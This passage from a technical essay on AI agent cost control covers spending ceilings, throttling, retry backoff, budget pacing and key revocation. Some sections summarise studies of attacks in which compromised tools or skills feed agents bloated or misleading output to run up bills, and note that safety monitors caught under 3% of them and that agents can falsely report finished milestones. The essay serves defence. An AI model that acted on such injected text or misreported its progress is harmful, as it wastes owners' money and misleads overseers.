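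An attacker who wants to disrupt the company may therefore be able to do so by using up its budget. An outsider could also try to trigger automatic revocation. The ceiling is still worth having, since the uncapped bill could have been far more than $1,000, but the owner should think about whose work stops when the money runs out.

Suppose the attack affects only the 20 runs that use one particular tool. The day's work would cost $190, so the $150 ceiling would block about 42 runs, about 38 of them unaffected by the attack. A $1 ceiling on each run would stop only the 20 affected runs, let the other 180 finish, and limit the total to $110.

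Attackers also weaken the case for generous ceilings, because an owner who bases a ceiling on past accidents assumes that nobody will cause runaway runs deliberately. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 runs a day, $6 was the best ceiling per run when a false stop cost $5 and there were ten runaway runs a day. If an attacker raises the number of runaway runs to 1,000 a day, the daily loss is $6,050 with the $6 ceiling and $2,500 with a $2 ceiling.

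### Answers from an approved tool

The most obvious way to run up someone's bill is to send many requests to a chatbot that they pay for. Zhang and colleagues study a way that requires no requests from the attacker. The victim has already connected an agent to a remote service, such as a document search, and the attacker has gained control of what that service sends back. An attack then goes like this:

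1. A user gives the agent an ordinary task.
2. The agent calls the approved service.
3. The service returns a plausible answer that is longer than necessary and may encourage the agent to continue.
4. The host adds the answer to the history, and the provider charges for it again on every later call.

The attacker sees the requests that reach the service and can adapt later answers to them. The attacker can't change the user's task, the host's instructions, the list of tools or the budget. The attacker also doesn't have the victim's API key and can't run code on the victim's machine.

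Zhang and colleagues tested the basic mechanism in eight short sessions, all with the same three-page search task and the same approved tool. When the tool added about 400 unnecessary tokens to its first answer only, the next three calls each had about 400 extra input tokens. When it added them to all three answers, the extra input rose from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The provider would charge for all of these, about 2,430 tokens, which is twice as many as the tool had added. When the host removed the extra text before sending the history on, the difference almost disappeared. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so a user who looked only at the answers would have seen nothing wrong. The cost comparison excludes two sessions with unexplained token counts, which leaves very little data, but the result matches the growth formula.

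Approving a tool doesn't limit what its results cost, because the service can keep the same address, name and description while its answers change from one call to the next. Checking each answer's format doesn't help much, since a 100,000-token document can have the same format as a short one. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, one such answer adds $6 to the bill over the next 30 model calls without caching, or about $0.83 with it.

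It is less clear who would do this. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how often attackers take control of an approved service or what they would gain. Wasting a stranger's money earns the attacker nothing directly, so a competitor or an extortionist seems more likely than an ordinary thief. A company that charges for each call to its tool would also profit if agents called the tool more often than necessary.

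### What the attacks cost

An attacker in this position can increase usage in three ways. Long tool results enlarge the input, results that prompt the model to write at length enlarge the output, and results that make the task look unfinished add turns.

Zhang and colleagues measured these effects in 243 runs, some attacked and some harmless, on models from six families. In the worst run, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. That ratio overstates the increase over a normal bill because ordinary agents also resend their history. One harmless run reached 209 times its first call.

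The multiple also depends heavily on the length of the first call. In a 20-call attack where each result adds 1,000 tokens, the resent results account for 190,000 tokens. If the starting prompt is 100 tokens, the total is 1,920 times the first call's token count. If the same attack starts with the 12,800 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, the multiple is only 35.

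The dollar figures are more useful. From a slightly larger set of runs, Zhang and colleagues could calculate the list-price cost of 69 attack sessions and 9 harmless ones. Fifty-one of the attack sessions cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. No harmless session cost more than $0.025. The table groups the attacks by what they mainly enlarge.

| Mainly enlarged | Priced attack sessions | Sessions above $0.10 | Highest cost |
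|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 63 | 48 | $3.40 |
| Number of turns | 3 | 2 | $1.07 |
| Output | 3 | 1 | $0.81 |

The last two rows include too few sessions to show that those attacks are weaker. The average attack session cost $0.82, almost 60 times the $0.014 average for harmless sessions, but the harmless sessions had a different task. The prices also leave out caching discounts, so some real bills would have been lower.

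The differences were much smaller in a fairer comparison, where attacked and harmless sessions had the same four turns and the prices included caching. The bluntest attack raised the cost by 25% on one provider and 31% on the other. Another raised it by 19% and 24%. A third, which kept its early answers short, cost almost the same as the harmless session on one provider and 12% less on the other.

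Most of the damage in the larger experiment therefore probably came from keeping the agent working. Runs with more turns had much higher multiples, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match in ranking). On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine runs of the bluntest attack ended within two turns, and their total input averaged 23 times that of the first call. The attack that started with small answers averaged 386 times. An attack that looks mild at first can cost more because it keeps the agent running longer.

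At $3.40 a session, a single attack does little financial damage. But a company that makes 1,000 runs a day through the same compromised service would lose about $820 a day at the average cost, and might not notice for weeks if the answers remained correct.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

The host controls which old tool results go into the next call, so it can reduce their cost. Zhang and colleagues tested three policies in 144 planned sessions on two providers, Groq and Mistral. The first policy kept every result in full. The second kept the latest result but replaced earlier ones with a short note of where they came from. The third replaced earlier results with a summary of their facts, which the host produced using fixed rules instead of paying for another model call.

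In half of the sessions, each new result repeated the facts so far, so the agent didn't need the old ones. The table shows how much more it cost to keep everything in those sessions, after caching discounts.

| Provider | Compared with deleting old results | Compared with compressing them |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | 22% more | 21% more |
| Mistral | 36% more | 30% more |

Compression saved nearly as much as deletion. The other half of the sessions were the tasks mentioned earlier, which needed facts from earlier results. Agents mostly completed these tasks with compressed histories and mostly failed them with deleted ones. With full histories, they also completed at least 10 of the 12 on each provider. A host that deletes old results to save money therefore also stops work that depends on them.

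The savings in this test came to about a hundredth of a cent per session, because each task had only three tool steps. More resent text would accumulate in a longer session. The tasks also suited compression unusually well, because they involved work like adding numbers, sorting values or finding the highest score, and a fixed rule can easily pick out the one number that matters in each result. A rule that keeps the important sentence in a contract or a web page would be much harder to write. A language model could do it, but that costs extra, and the model would have to read the attacker's text first.

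### Other measurements from 2026

Several other research groups measured similar attacks in 2026. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified the text of tool servers so that agents made long sequences of unnecessary tool calls before getting the answer. In 76% to 96% of tasks, depending on the model, the attack worked and the final answer was still correct. In the most extreme case, average output rose 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. At Sonnet 5.5's output price, the cost rose from less than a tenth of a cent to $0.57.

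The researchers ran the attack in a simulator on their own hardware, so they could measure its effect on other work on the same machines, which a bill doesn't show. That work slowed to about half its normal speed. When an attacked agent runs on shared equipment, its owner pays the bill, but other people may lose capacity too.

Two groups attacked agents through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Users often download them from strangers. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious skill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, using three commercial models. The skill increased input to between 2.7 and 16.4 times that of a normal request. Some of the models wrote small scripts to avoid the skill's pointless work, but the owner would still have to pay for resending the history. The most expensive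 result, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $1.01 at list prices instead of $0.19, and the agent never returned the expected answer.

*SkillBloat* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) rewrote 50 real skills so that coding agents did far more checking and reporting than they needed to. Average token use rose to between 5.4 and 10.1 times the normal amount across four combinations of agent and model, and the cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41. The averages count only the attempt that used the most tokens out of about 20 on each task. Since an agent's token use can easily double between identical runs, choosing the maximum exaggerates the effect somewhat. It is still a realistic measure of what a patient attacker could do, who can also try 20 versions and publish the one that uses the most tokens.

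The multiples from these experiments measure different things.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the multiple compares | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers from an approved tool | Total input with the first call's input | Up to 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Text from a tool server | Output with that of a normal run | 66 to 658 |
| Dong and colleagues | An installed skill | Input with that of a normal request | 2.7 to 16.4 |
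| Zheng and Chen | An installed skill | All tokens with those of the original skill | 5.4 to 10.1 on average |

A higher multiple doesn't always mean a larger bill, so the first attack isn't necessarily a thousand times worse than the last. The highest dollar figures given above, $3.40 and $5.41, are close together, and the larger comes from Zheng and Chen, whose highest multiple on any task was only about 76. All four attacks were experiments, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it.

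### Who should stop it

Zhang and colleagues looked for safeguards in public software that connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. They randomly sampled 100 code repositories and searched all the code in the 95 that were still public. Only 17 had a working limit on input size, rate of use, number of steps or cost, and only one of those had a limit on cost. Given the sample size, the share of all such repositories with a safeguard could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 27%.

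These figures are less alarming than they sound because the repositories mostly contain the tools' side of the connection, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should control what goes back to the model. The maintainers of MCP's Python software closed their report of the problem, also saying that limiting tool results is the host application's job. An owner couldn't rely on a safeguard in a tool that an attacker controlled. The audit also couldn't detect limits that operators set outside the code.

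Zhang and colleagues report that their automated testing found 36 flaws that could exhaust resources, across 16 of the 20 open-source agents they examined. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, blame such flaws on a lack of comprehensive resource limits.

General security advice only partly covers the problem. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of ten major risks, covers applications that allow excessive use of a model. It treats denial of wallet as one example, alongside overloaded systems and attempts to copy a model. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition of the list ranks the risk sixth, up from tenth. OWASP (2026) says that edition draws on thousands of real security incidents, but these relate to the whole list, so the new rank doesn't show that denial of wallet has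 become more common.

The 2025 entry recommends 15 measures, including rate limits, timeouts and monitoring for unusual use, but no cap on total spending. Its rate limits restrict the number of requests from a single source, which makes sense if the attacker is sending them. In an attack through a tool's answers, however, every request comes from a legitimate user's own agent. Even an attacker who does send requests may not need many. *ThinkTrap* (2026) describes single prompts that make a model generate text almost without end, and reports that the attack remained powerful under strict rate limits.

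Detection doesn't look promising either. Zhou and colleagues asked models to monitor their own behaviour and had separate safety models read the full record of each run. These monitors flagged less than 3% of the attacks, probably because they look for harmful or irrelevant content, and an unnecessary tool call is neither. Limits on tokens and tool calls did cap the cost, but the attack usually still worked and tended to use as much of the allowance as it could. With a ceiling of $5 per run, every attacked run may therefore cost the full $5.

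Zheng and Chen found that capping output made their attack less expensive but could also prevent the agent from finishing its task. Zhang and colleagues instead propose four rules that the host checks before each model call.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) try to limit the bill without abandoning the whole task. The host divides the task into fixed subtasks and gives each a one-time token budget based on what similar harmless work has used. Retrying or replanning doesn't renew that budget. The host confirms that a subtask is complete by checking a trusted record, such as the order database, rather than relying on the output of the agent or the tool. If a subtask runs out of tokens, the host can try to rescue it with tokens from a shared recovery pool, which it never refills.

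With this design, an attacker who controls one tool can waste the budgets of the subtasks that use it and then the recovery pool, but can't use the budgets of other subtasks. Completed work survives. But Chen and colleagues don't promise that recovery will succeed, and later subtasks can't start until the ones they depend on are complete. If the compromised tool is used early in the task, the attacker can still stop everything after it.

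## Throttling that responds to what the agent does

A fixed ceiling is the same for an agent one step from finishing and an agent repeating a failed call for the hundredth time. Software raises or lowers an adaptive ceiling during the work, according to something it measures. The ceiling may apply to the rate of calls, the number of agents running at once or the money available. The agent still can't exceed the current value, but to work out the cost of the worst run, the owner needs to know the highest value the software can set, not just the starting value.

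The right adjustment depends on whether the software measures load, suspicious behaviour or verified progress. Load is how busy a shared service is. High load usually isn't the agent's fault, so its rate limit should rise again when demand falls, but lower demand is no reason to increase its total budget. Suspicious behaviour, such as a history that grows unusually fast, is a sign that one particular run has gone wrong. Waiting won't fix that run, so its limit should stay low until someone has checked it. Verified progress is evidence from outside the agent that part of the task is done, and it can justify a larger total budget.

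### Responses short of a stop

AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends "graduated throttling and approval workflows rather than binary shutdown", so that throttled agents keep finishing tasks, but more slowly. The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Each call waits before the host sends it | A loop keeps spending, only more slowly |
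| Fewer parallel calls | Two sub-agents run at once, say, instead of ten | The job takes longer and costs about the same |
| Cheaper model | The gateway sends calls to a less expensive model | The work may be worse |
| Human approval | The next paid call waits until a person agrees | Someone has to be available |
| Pause | The host saves the agent's state and sends nothing | The task stands still until something resumes it |

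All five leave the agent's access in place, unlike permanent withdrawal. The first two slow spending without limiting the total, so their main benefit is giving the owner more time to notice a problem. The retry loop that spends $864 a day at one attempt every three seconds would spend $86 at one every 30 seconds. An owner who finds the loop after eight hours would have lost $29 instead of $288.

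A delay can also raise the bill by letting the cache expire. The input for the example agent's 100th call costs about $0.02 with the five-minute cache and $0.25 without it. If the agent makes a call every four minutes, it spends about $0.34 an hour on input. If a throttle stretches the gap to six minutes, every call misses the cache and the agent spends about $2.50 an hour. Throttling delays should therefore be much shorter than the cache's lifetime, or long enough to count as a pause.

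Changing models has a similar cost, since one model can't use another's saved work. Reading the same history for the first time would cost about $0.05 on a model at a fifth of the price, more than twice the cost of staying with the old model. Later calls would cost about half a cent, so the switch pays for itself by the third call, but it makes little sense for an agent that is nearly finished.

The software also needs a threshold for acting. AWS describes alarms at two and three standard deviations from normal, on figures such as tokens per session and the frequency of tool calls. An owner could delay calls at the lower threshold and ask a person at the higher one. A percentile of past runs is a better guide here too, because agent costs don't follow a bell curve. If runs cost $0.30 on average with a standard deviation of $0.50, the higher threshold is $1.80. With a bell curve, about 14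 runs in 10,000 would exceed it. In the service described earlier, where 1% of legitimate runs cost more than $2, at least 100 in 10,000 would.

### Raising slowly, cutting fast

Internet connections have shared network capacity since the 1980s with a method called additive increase, multiplicative decrease. While there is room, a sender raises its limit by a fixed amount. When the network is congested, the sender multiplies the limit by a fraction:

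**next limit = limit + a, if there is room**

**next limit = limit × b, if there is congestion**

With a = 2 and b = 0.5, a limit of 16 rises to 18 and then 20, falls to 10 when congestion appears, and then climbs again. It makes sense to raise the limit slowly and cut it sharply because a limit that is too high slows everyone down, while one that is slightly too low wastes only a little capacity.

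The method also divides capacity fairly without messages between the hosts. Suppose one host runs 30 agents and another runs 10 on a service with room for 40. When the service is next congested, each host halves its count, to 15 and 5, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 10. Adding 2 agents to each leaves the gap at 10, and the next cut reduces it to 5. After a few cuts, the two hosts have nearly equal shares.

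*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that share a company's own graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs' memory stores intermediate work on each agent's history, much like a prompt cache. While an agent waits for a tool, other agents' data can push its saved work out of memory, so the GPUs must recompute it. In one large run, this recomputation took 49.1% of the total time, so adding agents slowed the whole batch.

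Their software, also called CONCUR, sets how many agents may run:

- If memory use is below 20%, it admits two more agents.
- If memory use is above 50% and fewer than 20% of lookups find saved work, it halves the number.
- Otherwise, it leaves the number alone.

CONCUR pauses an agent only between steps, so it doesn't cut off any calls, and it keeps the agent's state. With 256 agents on eight GPUs, the batch took 362 seconds with CONCUR and 1,480 without any limit. A fixed cap on simultaneous requests increased the time to 2,049 seconds because it often delayed long-running agents until their saved work was gone. Chen and colleagues also tested fixed limits of 30, 32, 64 and 128 agents on two GPUs, and all were slower than CONCUR's adaptive limit.

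However, the results depend heavily on the thresholds. When the researchers lowered the 20% memory threshold to 10%, the eight-GPU batch took 2,894 seconds, almost twice as long as with no control. When they raised the 50% threshold to 80%, it took 1,898 seconds. An adaptive ceiling has more settings than a fixed one, and an owner who guesses them may be worse off than with no ceiling.

The experiment measured time, not money. An owner who pays a provider by the token could use the same method, treating refused requests as the sign of congestion. But if the provider has spare capacity, the method will keep raising the limit for an agent stuck in a loop.

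### Google's rule for holding back requests

Refusing a request also takes work. A service that receives enough excess requests can spend most of its capacity turning them away. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a remedy in which the client, meaning the program that sends the requests, holds some of them back. Over the last two minutes, each client counts the requests its application tried to make and the number the service accepted. It then rejects each new request itself with this probability:

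**max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))**

With 1,000 requests, 400 accepts and K = 2, the probability that the client holds back a request is (1,000 − 800) / 1,001, or about 0.20. The client sends about 800 requests, and the service accepts 400 and refuses the rest. The count of 1,000 includes the requests that the client held back, so the probability rises if the application tries more often.

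K sets how many requests the client sends for each one the service accepts. With K = 1.1, the probability rises to 0.56, and the client sends about 440 requests, of which the service refuses only 40. Google generally prefers K = 2 despite the waste, because clients that send more requests find out sooner when the service has recovered.

The 1 in the denominator keeps the probability below 100%. Apache Beam, a data-processing system, uses the same formula in its adaptive throttler, and according to a comment in the code, requests could otherwise fall to zero. A client with 99 requests and no accepts still sends about one in a hundred, so it can discover when the service is working again.

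Google warns that the rule may not suit clients that send requests only occasionally. An agent that makes a call every 30 seconds has four requests in its two-minute record, so a single refusal changes the result a lot. The rule therefore works better in a gateway, or in a host that runs many agents.

Google also assigns each request one of four levels of importance, and any further requests made on its behalf inherit that level. An overloaded service rejects the least important requests first. This would help with the shared pool in Khan's experiment, where the host handled sub-agents' requests in the order they arrived. If sub-agents inherited the importance of their parent's task, work on an overnight report would slow down before work on a customer's question.

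### Refusals and retries

A web service answers each request with a status code. Code 429, "Too Many Requests", normally means the caller should slow down. It may come with a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait. Code 403, "Forbidden", means the service won't carry out the request, and repeating it soon is usually pointless.

Microsoft's gateway returns a 429 when a project exceeds its tokens-per-minute limit and a 403 when a caller has used up its total quota. The quota may reset every hour or only once a year, so the host should also check when it resets. As the Anthropic example showed, other providers also use 429 for a monthly cap, so the code alone doesn't always show which kind of limit was reached.

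Without a stated waiting time, the host should wait longer after each failure and add some randomness. *Resilience Patterns* gives this version:

**wait = random time between 0 and min(cap, base × 2^attempt)**

With a base of 1 second, a cap of 30 seconds and attempts numbered from 0, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 30 seconds. Random waits spread out the retries when many agents fail together. If 1,000 agents all wait 16 seconds, the service gets 1,000 requests at once, but if each agent waits a random time up to 16 seconds, it gets about 63 a second. *Resilience Patterns* cites simulations by Marc Brooker in which this randomness cut the clients' total work by more than half.

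When a search tool refuses a request, the host should wait rather than pass the refusal to the model as the tool's result. The model may request the same search again, and each such request is another paid model call with the whole history attached. Having the host wait 16 seconds costs nothing.

Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives an example with three layers above an overloaded database. Each layer makes up to four attempts, so one user action can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. An agent can easily have three such layers, because the provider's software library, the host and the model may each repeat a failed call. At three cents per attempt, 64 attempts at one intended call would cost $1.92. Services often don't charge for calls they refuse, but they may charge for a call that ran but timed out before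 the response arrived.

Google's remedy is to retry a request only from the layer directly above the one that refused it. That layer gives up after three attempts, then returns an error that means "overloaded; don't retry" to the layers above it. Each client also stops retrying once retries make up 10% of its requests. With the three-attempt limit alone, a badly overloaded service can receive almost three times its normal number of requests, and adding the 10% limit reduces that to about 1.1 times.

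### How overload outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original surge has ended. Google describes a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It refuses 100, which are retried a second later along with the next 10,100. The service then refuses 200, then 300, and so on. Even if demand later falls to 9,000, the service may not recover, because refusing retries uses capacity or because some servers have crashed.

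Suppose refusing a request takes half as much work as serving one, every refused request is retried a second later, and demand has fallen to 9,000 new requests a second. The table shows whether the system recovers if 1,500 or 3,000 retries are waiting at that moment.

| Second | Requests, starting with 1,500 retries | Served | Requests, starting with 3,000 retries | Served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
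| 1 | 10,500 | 9,500 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 7,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |

New demand is the same in both cases. Once more than 2,000 retries are waiting, refusals take up so much capacity that the backlog grows every second.

To escape, the callers have to cut their requests far below the normal level and then increase them gradually. If only a tenth of the servers in Google's example are still healthy, the load has to drop to about 1,000 requests a second. A circuit breaker automatically stops all requests to a failing service for a while. Microsoft's gateway offers one for services that fail or throttle requests.

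IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* notes that a circuit breaker leaves a system either fully on or fully off, which is hard to test, and can slow recovery by blocking requests that the service could have handled. When a tool fails, the breaker should pause any agent run that needs it. Otherwise the agent may keep making paid model calls about a tool that isn't working.

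### Putting a price on spending

Online advertisers have a problem similar to an agent owner's. They bid in thousands of auctions a day from a fixed budget, and software that bids too high in the morning has nothing left for the evening. *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2026) describes the usual solution, called pacing. The software applies a penalty to spending, which rises when money goes too fast and makes later bids lower. The paper cites Balseiro and Gur (2019) for this method.

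A simple version appears in *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026):

**pace = share of the budget left / share of the time left**

**price = normal price / pace**

If half the day remains but only a quarter of the money, the pace is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 and the price doubles. The software then makes only purchases whose expected value justifies the higher price. The method is a rule of thumb, with no proof that it keeps spending on track.

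Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, uses pacing to choose a language model for each request. The software estimates how well each model would answer and subtracts a penalty for its cost. After each request, it updates the price:

**new price = old price + 0.05 × (recent average cost / target cost − 1)**

The price stays between 0 and 5. If the target is one cent and recent requests average two, the price rises by 0.05 each time, making the software less likely to choose expensive models. When the price is above zero, the software also rules out the most expensive models entirely. On 1,824 test prompts, average costs stayed within 0.4% of the target. But a target for the average cost doesn't limit total spending, since twice as many requests will cost about twice as much.

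Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, come closer to an agent's situation, with a fixed total budget and up to four attempts at each task. Their software subtracts a cautious estimate of the next call's cost, multiplied by the current price, from the chance that the call will succeed. After a failure, it retries only if the result is above a threshold. The threshold rises with each attempt and with any overspending on that task. With 2.5 cents for a set of maths problems, it solved 216 on average, compared with 101 for the best alternative. (Like any post-call check, its budget limit could overshoot on the last call.)

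Refusing poor retries seems to have mattered more than the slower of the software's two spending adjustments. With a budget of five cents, removing the retry check reduced the maths problems solved from 291 to 192. Freezing the slower adjustment reduced them only to 286, a difference that could easily be chance with three runs of each version. The full version solved 130 science questions, compared with 63 without the retry check and 117 with the slower adjustment frozen. For an owner who wants to save money, a stricter rule on retries is probably the better place to start.

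None of these tests involved agents that call tools. Two other papers apply spending prices to agents, but neither adjusts the price during a run. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses prices in training to penalise an agent that overspends more often than an allowed rate. *ZEBRA* (2026) uses a price to divide a budget among the phases of a job before work begins, and the shares then stay fixed. Live pacing of tool-calling agents still appears largely untested.

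Pacing would also need some changes to work for agents. An advertiser who skips one auction loses little, but an agent that skips step 12 may not be able to do step 13. An agent's costs also rise during a run as its history grows. In the 20-call example from earlier, the first ten calls use only 65,000 of the 230,000 input tokens. If the budget is exactly 230,000, the agent is on course at that point, with 72% of its budget and 50% of its calls left. But the pace is 1.43, so the price falls and encourages extra spending that would put the agent over budget. A pacing rule for agents should compare spending with the expected cost curve instead of a straight line. Pacing is easier to apply across a queue of separate tasks, where the host can choose a model for each one.

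### Four rules for suspicious runs

Zhang and colleagues propose four rules that respond to the behaviour of a single run. The rules cover the size of the prompt, its growth since the previous call, the depth and number of tool calls, and the cost so far. The host applies them before it sends a tool's result back to the model, and ends the session if any rule trips. The researchers tested three settings.

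| Rule | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per model call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth in tokens since the last call | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
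| Cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Growth trips the moderate rule if it exceeds 10,000 tokens, or if it exceeds both 2,000 tokens and three times the first prompt. The two conditions combine into one limit:

**growth limit = min(10,000, max(2,000, 3 × first prompt))**

The growth limit for a first prompt of 3,000 tokens is 9,000 tokens, so growth of 6,000 passes and growth of 9,500 trips the rule. The limit for a 500-token first prompt is 2,000, because small prompts can multiply in size during ordinary work. Claude Code starts with 12,800 tokens, which gives it a limit of 10,000.

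Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks in which a compromised tool's answers drove up costs. All three settings stopped every attack. The growth rule contributed most. Without it, the other rules stopped most types of attack two to four turns later, after 4 to 15 times as much spending.

A replay can't show how an attacker would respond to the rules, so the researchers also built seven test cases, most of them designed to keep growth below the limit. One grew by exactly 9,999 tokens at a time. The other rules caught these, and none cost more than $0.105. They went slightly over the $0.10 limit because spending is checked after each call, which usually allows a small overshoot. In a separate live test, the rules stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions, and a provider's limit on request size had already stopped the other two.

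To measure false triggers, Zhang and colleagues applied the moderate growth rule to 1,050 harmless runs. It tripped in two (0.19%), both of which had very small first prompts. The runs came from 210 tasks on five combinations of provider and model, so they are not 1,050 independent tests. The tasks also used simulated tool results and at most eight turns, while real agents read longer material. A research paper of 125,000 tokens would trip the growth rule at every setting, even if the user wanted the agent to read it.

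A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens stopped all six types of attack and had no false triggers in the same 1,050 runs. But it let through 26.1% of the attacks' spending on average, compared with 5.1% for a slightly modified growth rule. On an attack costing $0.82, the average in the earlier experiment, about $0.21 gets through instead of $0.04. An owner with a few runs a day may prefer the simpler ceiling.

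The depth limit caused much more trouble. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and the moderate limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted every one at the sixth turn. They then applied the depth limit only when the history was also growing abnormally. The revised limit interrupted none of the 60, and the rules together still stopped all 41 attacks.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had used the same 60 workflows to design the new version. The original result was also unavoidable, since an eight-step task can't fit within five steps. In the constructed tests, the depth rule stopped several attacks with slow growth. With the new version, those attacks could continue until they reached another limit, such as the one on cost. Even so, the change is sensible for most owners, because a long run with modest growth is usually a long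 task. The $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven of the 60 workflows.

### Budgets that grow with progress

Zhang and colleagues tried raising an agent's spending ceiling as it completed checked milestones, so that the ceiling wouldn't stop useful work. Each agent started with $0.10. The host raised the ceiling to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, leaving money for the final answer.

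Agents ran 24 workflows once with this progress-based budget and once with a fixed $0.10 ceiling, with the other three rules switched off. They finished 22 workflows with the progress-based budget and 13 with the fixed ceiling. The fixed ceiling stopped nine workflows, all after the agents had completed nine of the ten milestones. Tool errors caused two failures under each budget.

These results don't show that checking progress helped. One group of agents could spend $0.16 and the other only $0.10, so a fixed ceiling of $0.16 might have let the same 22 tasks finish. The order of the runs may also have mattered. Eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed-budget run went first. When it went second, 42.7% of its input came from the cache, compared with 14.7% when it went first, which made the same work cheaper. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

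A fair test would add a third group with a fixed $0.16 ceiling. Agents on the progress-based budget probably wouldn't finish more tasks than that group, but they would spend less on failed runs, because an agent that never reached the seventh milestone would stop at $0.10 instead of $0.16. If a tenth of 10,000 daily runs got stuck before that milestone and spent their full budget, the saving would be $60 a day. The owner would have to weigh that against the cost of building the checks.

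The host has to do the checks. Zhang and colleagues don't release any money on the basis of reports from the model or its tools. A model writes its progress report from the same history that may have led to its errors, so an agent stuck in a loop can mistakenly report that it is nearly done. An attacker who controls a tool can add a line to its answer saying that the next milestone is complete, and the model may repeat it.

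Suppose each claim of progress releases $0.03 and each attempt costs $0.03. An agent that claims progress after every attempt never runs out of money, so its spending has no ceiling. If the host instead releases money only for milestones it has verified, and only once for each, the host knows the most the agent can spend before the agent starts.

For a coding agent, the host could run tests that the agent can't edit. For purchases, it could check an order database, as in *Bounded Autonomy*. Research and writing have fewer milestones that software can check, so a person may have to read the work so far before approving more money. One approval halfway through a $20 task is probably worth a few minutes of someone's time, but a request every ten cents would take more attention than the savings justify.

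## Withdrawing access

Throttling an agent does little good if someone has stolen its key or the owner no longer wants any of its work. The owner then has to revoke the agent's access. This is difficult because a deleted key can keep working for several minutes, and a job the agent has already started may not need the key.

### What restores access

Throttling, suspension and revocation differ in what it takes for the agent to get its full access back.

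| Measure | What the agent can do meanwhile | What restores full access |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Work slowly or wait | Time, or lower demand |
| Suspension | Nothing with that credential | A review, after which the same credential works again |
| Revocation | Nothing with that credential | A new grant, usually with a new credential |

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one. The difference matters most when a key has leaked, because restoring the old key would also restore the thief's access. But if the owner blocked an agent over an unusual bill that turns out to be correct, the old key is safe to restore, and replacing it would needlessly break anything else that uses it.

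Products don't always use the words this way. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested a gateway whose "revocation" ends by itself after 15 minutes, so a blocked agent only has to wait. A temporary block is sensible when the evidence is weak, but it is a poor response to a stolen key, which works again once the block ends.

### Triggers and the evidence for them

| Trigger | Evidence needed | Sensible first response |
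|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches its ceiling | An up-to-date total that includes only the spending under that ceiling | Suspend until someone approves more money |
| Its rate of calls or spending is abnormal | A comparison with past runs of similar work | Throttle, then suspend if it continues |
| A service keeps refusing its requests | The refusal codes, since a 429 may only mean the service is busy | Pause the run and check what it was trying to do |
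| Its key has leaked | The key in a public place, or calls from an unknown machine | Revoke the key and issue a new one |
| A person orders a stop | Proof of who gave the order and that they have the authority | Follow the order |

The harder a response is to undo, the stronger the evidence for it should usually be. A mistaken suspension lasts until someone reviews it, while undoing a mistaken revocation also requires issuing a new credential and installing it everywhere the old one was used.

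A suspected key leak is the exception, because waiting to confirm it can cost more than replacing a key that turns out to be safe. If a thief could be spending $5 a minute, an hour of investigation costs up to $300, while replacing the key might take an engineer half an hour.

### How to make a credential stop working

The simplest method is to delete the agent's API key. But a large provider checks keys on many servers, and the deletion has to reach all of them. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, created and deleted a Google key in each of ten trials, then sent three to five requests a second until they stopped succeeding. The keys worked for about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google first declined to change this, then reopened the report in May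 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may now be shorter. A delay this long is avoidable, since Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute and its service-account keys after about five seconds.

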